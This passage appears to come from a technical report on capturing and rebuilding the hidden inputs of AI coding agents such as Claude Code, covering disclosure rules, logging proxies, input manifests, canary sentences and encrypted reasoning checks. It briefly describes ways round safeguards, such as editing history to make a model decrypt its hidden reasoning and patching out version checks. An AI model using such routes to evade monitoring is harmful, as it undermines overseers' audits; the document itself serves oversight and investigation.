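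An agency could use this option to ask OpenAI about its standing hidden message. But the memo covers what vendors disclose when an agency buys a model, so the answer would not show what the model received on a given day. In a footnote, Vought suggests that agencies consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new features. He also tells agencies to avoid demanding "sensitive technical data" where practicable. His example is model weights, though a vendor might argue that prompts count too.

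One of the memo's principles does favor openness. It bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily access them. A partisan instruction that would break this rule in a hidden prompt might be allowed in a prompt that users can read.

Lawfare criticized the memo for giving vendors flexibility over what they disclose and letting them evaluate their own performance. The memo does not cover national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the White House budget office extends it.

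The General Services Administration (GSA), a federal purchasing agency, added its own contract terms on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that a contractor must notify the government within seven days of changes that materially increase bias, weaken safety guardrails or behavioral constraints, or make outputs worse or less truthful.

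A new line in a system prompt could do any of these, so the duty might cover some hidden changes. But the duty depends on the contractor noticing the effect. Anthropic's internal tests found no harm from Claude Code's length limit, so a similar duty would not have led Anthropic to warn anyone when the limit was released. An instruction that made a model more cautious might not require notice either, unless it also made the answers worse.

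The GSA's definitions may also help contractors avoid disclosing hidden text. The final terms exclude "technical system-level generated information" from the definition of data outputs, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A contractor could try to argue that this phrase covers internal prompts and logs. The June draft explicitly exempted trade secrets from disclosure, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

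### Logging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act comes closer to covering individual runs, because it requires high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, to keep logs. Most coding agents are not high-risk systems, so the requirement would not apply to them.

Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks applicants with a model it reaches through an API. Article 12 requires that the tool be able to automatically record events throughout its lifetime, including those relevant to identifying risks and monitoring how the tool works. It does not mention prompts, reminders or retrieved text. It specifies what logs must contain only for some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched and the input that produced a match.

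Articles 19 and 26 require the tool's maker and the employer to keep logs for at least six months, but only those under their control. If the model's provider adds an instruction on its own servers, neither has a log of it. Article 25 requires the maker and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply. The maker could use that agreement to ask for the added text, but the article does not specifically entitle the maker to it.

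These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

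## How can missing context be captured or reconstructed?

An operator can record everything a harness sends to the provider, without waiting for a company to disclose it, because it first passes through machines the operator controls. If nobody recorded a run, an investigator has to rebuild its input from old versions of the harness, saved settings and backups, and guess at some of it.

### Recording requests as they leave

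*cchistory* (Zechner, 2025) describes claude-trace, a tool that copies every request Claude Code makes. Claude Code was then a JavaScript program that sent its requests with the standard fetch function. The tool replaced fetch with a version that also wrote each request and response to a file.

Willison (2025) used *claude-trace* to record the definition of the tool Claude used to launch subagents, which included the statement that a subagent's outputs "should generally be trusted". If a main agent repeated a subagent's mistake without checking it, that line would be a plausible reason. A record of only the messages and tool calls would not contain it.

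claude-trace also recorded calls outside the main conversation. When Claude wanted to run a shell command, Claude Code sent the command to the smaller Haiku model and asked for its prefix, such as "git status". Users could approve a prefix in advance. If Haiku suspected that a second command was hidden inside the first, it returned a warning, and Claude Code asked the user to confirm. Without the Haiku call, an investigator would see Claude Code ask about a command the user had apparently already approved.

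A recorder at this point still misses whatever the provider adds, and it can store encrypted reasoning but not decrypt it. It can also record text that the model never receives. For example, Claude Code starts its system prompt with a short attribution block that contains its version number and a fingerprint computed from the conversation. Anthropic says its API strips this block before processing the request. The block still helps investigators because it puts the version number in every saved request.

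claude-trace's method does not work with current versions of Claude Code. Since version 2.1.113, which Anthropic (2026) released in April, the installed command no longer runs on Node, the JavaScript system that claude-trace modified. The usual alternative is a proxy that saves each request, forwards it to Anthropic, and saves the response. Claude Code has a setting for the proxy's address. Administrators can also make that address the only one a managed machine may use, in which case, according to Anthropic, Claude Code refuses any session that points elsewhere.

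The proxy should save request headers as well as bodies. Claude Code puts agent identifiers in the headers, including one that appears only in requests from subagents (agents started by another agent). These identifiers help separate a subagent's requests from its parent's, which Apache SkyWalking's developers could not do from the bodies alone.

### When recording changes the run

Routing Claude Code through a proxy can change its input. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Environment variables* warned that Claude Code turned off tool search by default when requests went to an address other than Anthropic's. Claude Code then loaded every MCP tool definition at the start, which could add several thousand tokens. Operators could turn tool search back on if their proxy supported it. Anthropic had reworded the warning by November, so the default may have changed.

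Sessions behind a proxy may also run without fetching feature flags, according to Anthropic's changelog (2026). Such sessions could therefore get a different system prompt than sessions that connect directly. To check, an operator can save one request from a direct session with Claude Code's built-in logging and compare it with one from the proxy.

An operator can also reduce the differences by turning off flag fetching for everyone. Since November 2026, Claude Code has had a setting that does this without turning off telemetry. Every flag then takes the default built into that version, so readers of a trace can infer much more about the prompt from the version number. However, some features stop working.

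### An input manifest

A saved request records the text sent to the model but not where each piece came from. An input manifest, kept with the trace, lists the origin of each piece of text in each model call. The example below is an entry for a startup hook that printed 30,000 characters of project rules, of which Claude Code passed on only a preview.

| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
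| Source | The file, program or service that supplied the text | `project-rules.sh`, a startup hook |
| Author | Who wrote the text | The project's developers |
| Version | The version of the source | The script's Git commit |
| Hash | A digest of the exact text in the request | SHA-256 of the reminder |
| Role | The role the harness gave the text | User |
| Position | Its place in the request | Before the user's first prompt |
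| Trigger | Why the harness added it | Session start |
| Token count | Its length as the model received it | About 500 |
| Cut | Whether the harness shortened it | Yes, to 2,000 of 30,000 characters |

The harness should hash the text after shortening it and adding any wrapper, because the model reads the wrapper too. For generated text, such as a list of uncommitted files, the version identifies only the script that produced it, so the operator also needs a copy of the output.

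The "cut" field should allow "unknown" as a value, because recording "unknown" is better than guessing that the whole text arrived. In MemUse, Xu and colleagues mark each memory entry as full, clipped or unknown.

The harness is the best place to create the manifest, because its code contains the reason each piece was added. The developer of an open harness such as OPENDEV could make it write an entry whenever a detector inserts a reminder. A proxy can determine the hash, role, position and approximate token count, but it has to infer the source and trigger. For Claude Code, the hook event for loaded instruction files can supply some of this information. Claude Code Changelog's *v2.1.69* (2026) dates that event to March 2026, so it isn't available for older sessions.

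A manifest also has to record what leaves the input. When Claude Code compacts a conversation, it summarizes away rules that it loaded only because Claude opened a matching file. According to Anthropic, it then re-reads up to five recently modified files, but replaces any file over 5,000 tokens with a reference to its path. Suppose a rule about test files loads at call 10, compaction removes it at call 30, and Claude breaks it at call 35. A manifest that lists only additions would make it look as if Claude disobeyed a rule that was still in its input. A separate list of what the input contains at each call avoids this error.

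### How much storage this takes

Separate lists can share one copy of the text. The auth task began with 7,850 tokens of startup text. An agent that sends that text in each of 50 calls sends 392,500 tokens in total, or about 1.6 MB at four characters per token.

If the operator stores each distinct text once and identifies it by its hash, the stored text is only the original 7,850 tokens, about 31 KB. The manifest lists seven hashes for each of 50 calls, or 350 in total. A SHA-256 hash is usually written as 64 characters, so these references add about 22 KB. The total is about 3% of the size of the full copies, not counting the other manifest fields.

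The savings are also large for the conversation itself. If each call adds 1,000 tokens that all later calls repeat, the 50 requests contain 1,225,000 tokens of earlier conversation, but only 49,000 of them are distinct.

Small changes can make this method fail if the operator hashes large blocks. Before version 2.1.181, Claude Code's attribution block contained a different token in every request when the user had set a custom address, according to Anthropic. A hash of the whole system prompt would have changed on every call, even if the instructions stayed the same. Hashing the attribution block separately solves this. The operator can then test the store by rebuilding a few requests and comparing them with the originals.

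### Testing a trace with marked sentences

Operators can find gaps in a trace before an incident by planting a harmless sentence in each channel that supplies context to the agent. Each sentence contains a code that appears nowhere else, such as "heron-41" in "The sample project heron-41 has a blue logo." The operator then runs a short task and searches the trace for each code. Plain statements work better than commands, which Claude might treat as a prompt injection.

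| Channel | Where to put the sentence | What could spoil the test |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | In the visible text of CLAUDE.md | Putting it in an HTML comment, which Claude Code may remove |
| Hook | Near the start of the hook's output | Output so long that the model receives only a preview |
| Memory | In the first 200 lines of the memory index | Putting it in a note that Claude never opens |
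| Retrieved document | In the passage that the test question should find | Putting it in another passage of the same document |

A code such as heron-41 could be missing from a trace because the recorder dropped the text or because the model never received it. A saved request body shows which happened. Without one, the operator can ask the model to repeat, without using any tools, every sentence about sample projects in its input. If the model quotes heron-41, the trace is missing text that the model received. If it doesn't mention the code, the cause remains unclear.

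When Claude Code runs with the three ordinary content settings on but detailed tracing off, the trace should contain at most the sentence from the retrieved document. The other three arrive as injected text, which those settings do not export.

A second code at the end of a long text shows whether the recorder shortened the text. The test is also worth repeating in a subagent, after compaction, and after each harness update. The test covers only channels that the operator can write to, so it can't reveal gaps in the provider's layer.

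### Rebuilding the prompt of an old version

The harness version is a good place to start when reconstructing the context of a past run. Zechner built cchistory to recover the prompts of old Claude Code versions. It downloads a version from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, runs it with the prompt "hello", and uses claude-trace to save the request. The program file contains the prompts, but Claude Code fills in parts of them as it runs, so reading the file is not enough. Old versions would not start once they were out of date, so cchistory first removes the version check.

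Zechner compared version 1.0.0 with version 1.0.67, from August 2025, and found that Anthropic had dropped instructions to clean up files created for testing or debugging and to explain non-trivial shell commands. If an agent deleted a test script that summer, the version could show whether Claude had been told to delete such files. A user might have noticed the missing explanations and blamed the model.

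An archive also needs the tool definitions, because they can change more than the system prompt does. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) reports that the move to version 2.0 added 7 lines to the system prompt and removed 26, while it added 70 lines to the tool definitions and removed 88.

cchistory's captures may still differ from what a particular user's agent received. They come from someone else's machine, with that person's settings, and an old version that fetches feature flags today may not get the values it got a year ago. The "hello" run is also non-interactive. *How Claude Code Builds a System Prompt* (2026), an analysis of the leaked source code, lists a passage on shell commands that Claude Code leaves out of non-interactive sessions, so a capture made this way would lack it.

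Other archives extract text from each release. Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026) covered 157 versions by 17 April. It includes about 40 system reminders, and a one-word test would probably never trigger most of them. In *claude-code-changelog*, marckrenn also tracks feature flags and warns that a prompt can move to a different file or appear in several. A missing file therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic removed the text.

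Finding a passage in the program doesn't prove that a user's model received it. The Claude Code source code that leaked in spring 2026 already contained the short-lived limits on answer length, but applied them only to Anthropic's employees. Before the limits reached customers, someone who found them in the code could have wrongly blamed them for a customer's short answers.

For conversations in Claude's apps, Anthropic's published prompts are a better source. *Claude system prompts as a git timeline* (Willison, 2026) describes a dated archive of these prompts, where ordinary Git commands can trace a sentence to the revision that introduced it.

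### Settings, memory and the strength of the evidence

Settings help an investigator work out which conditional passages applied. Since version 2.1.274, Claude Code has let operators log the settings an organization imposes on it, with sensitive values removed, along with a hash of the complete settings. An investigator who finds an old settings file may be able to use the hash to check that it is the right one.

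An agent's memory is easier to reconstruct if the operator backs it up at the start of each session. If the operator only makes nightly backups, an investigator can compare the backups from before and after the run. If an entry is the same in both, the agent probably received that wording, though someone could have changed it and changed it back. If the entry differs, the agent could have received either wording.

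| Evidence | What it supports | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A request body saved during the run | What the harness sent | Near certain |
| A stored text that matches a hash from the run | The wording of that text | Near certain |
| A new run of the same version with the same settings | The system prompt and tool definitions | High for fixed passages, lower for conditional ones |
| The instruction file at the right commit | The project's rules | High, unless the file had unsaved changes in Git or outside imports |
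| Matching memory backups from before and after the run | The wording of a memory entry | Fairly high |
| The current memory file | The wording of a memory entry | Low |
| A passage in the program file | What the harness could have sent | Low as evidence that it did |

An investigator can also check the rebuilt input by counting its tokens, allowing for known additions such as the 286-token prompt that Anthropic adds for Opus 5.5, and comparing the total with the input token count in the trace. A gap of 2,000 tokens means the reconstruction is wrong somewhere. A match makes the reconstruction more plausible but doesn't confirm the wording, because two different instructions can have the same length.

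### Asking the model about the provider's text

An archive of the harness does not contain what the provider added, but harmless questions can reveal some of it. For example, an operator can test whether a provider supplies the date by sending a request with no date and no tools and asking what day it is. If the model answers correctly several times, the date was almost certainly in its input. Asking when the local date differs from the UTC date shows which one the provider uses. Repeating the question with each tool attached shows whether a tool adds its own date.

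A question that asks a model about its context should not contain the answer. A useful control for a question like Willison's about GPT-5's "oververbosity" is to ask about an invented setting, such as "overformality". If the model confidently gives a number for that too, its answer about the real setting is much weaker evidence.

A denial is much weaker evidence than a correct date. The model may have instructions not to mention the text, or may fail to recognize it from the question's description. The provider may add the text only under conditions that the question doesn't meet. For example, if a classifier adds a safety instruction when it detects likely malware, a question about hidden instructions probably won't trigger the classifier. The model's denial could then be accurate, even if the model had received the instruction in the run under investigation.

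If an investigator finds Claude Code's attribution block in a request and asks Claude about it, Claude should say that it can't see one, because Anthropic removed it. Someone could mistake that correct answer for concealment.

Only the provider can supply the exact text it added to a particular request, what triggered the addition, and which version was in use that day. Anthropic already reports one kind of server-side change in its responses. Its developer documentation, *Preserved thinking*, describes a response field, `input_transformations`, that lists certain blocks of Claude's earlier reasoning that the API dropped or let through. A similar field could list the text that a provider added, or at least its hash. Operators need to save responses as well as requests to capture such fields.

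### Why histories must stay exact

The API drops these encrypted "thinking blocks" partly because newer Claude models check the reasoning that developers send back against the history that produced it. The API can reject a request if the system prompt, the tools or any message before a thinking block has changed. Developers can instead have the API drop the affected blocks, and Claude then answers without that reasoning.

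Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* explains that the check is meant to stop people from copying Claude's abilities into other models. Without it, a user could edit the conversation before a block of encrypted reasoning and get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning. The check applies to every API account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. For Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

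This makes it harder to replay a run with one instruction changed. Suppose an investigator removes a reminder from call 10 and restarts the agent at call 20. The reasoning blocks produced after the reminder no longer match their history, so the investigator has to drop them. If the agent then behaves differently, the cause could be the missing reminder or the missing reasoning. For a fairer comparison, the investigator could run a second replay that keeps the reminder but drops the same blocks.

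The check could also help confirm a reconstruction. If an investigator has an encrypted block and rebuilds the history before it, a request that passes the check is strong evidence that the system prompt, tools and messages are right. This works only if the check applies to the investigator's account and the block does not appear in `input_transformations`. For some models, the block must also come from that account or a linked one, because otherwise the API drops it without an error. A proxy can save a copy of the block, but Claude Code's own logging of request bodies redacts it.

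Operators often remove passwords or personal data from stored conversations, but after any such edit, later reasoning no longer matches the conversation that precedes it. Anthropic tells developers who do this to remove every thinking block after the first place where the deleted text appeared. An operator who may want to resume or replay a run therefore needs an exact copy under tight access controls and a separate redacted copy for everyone else.
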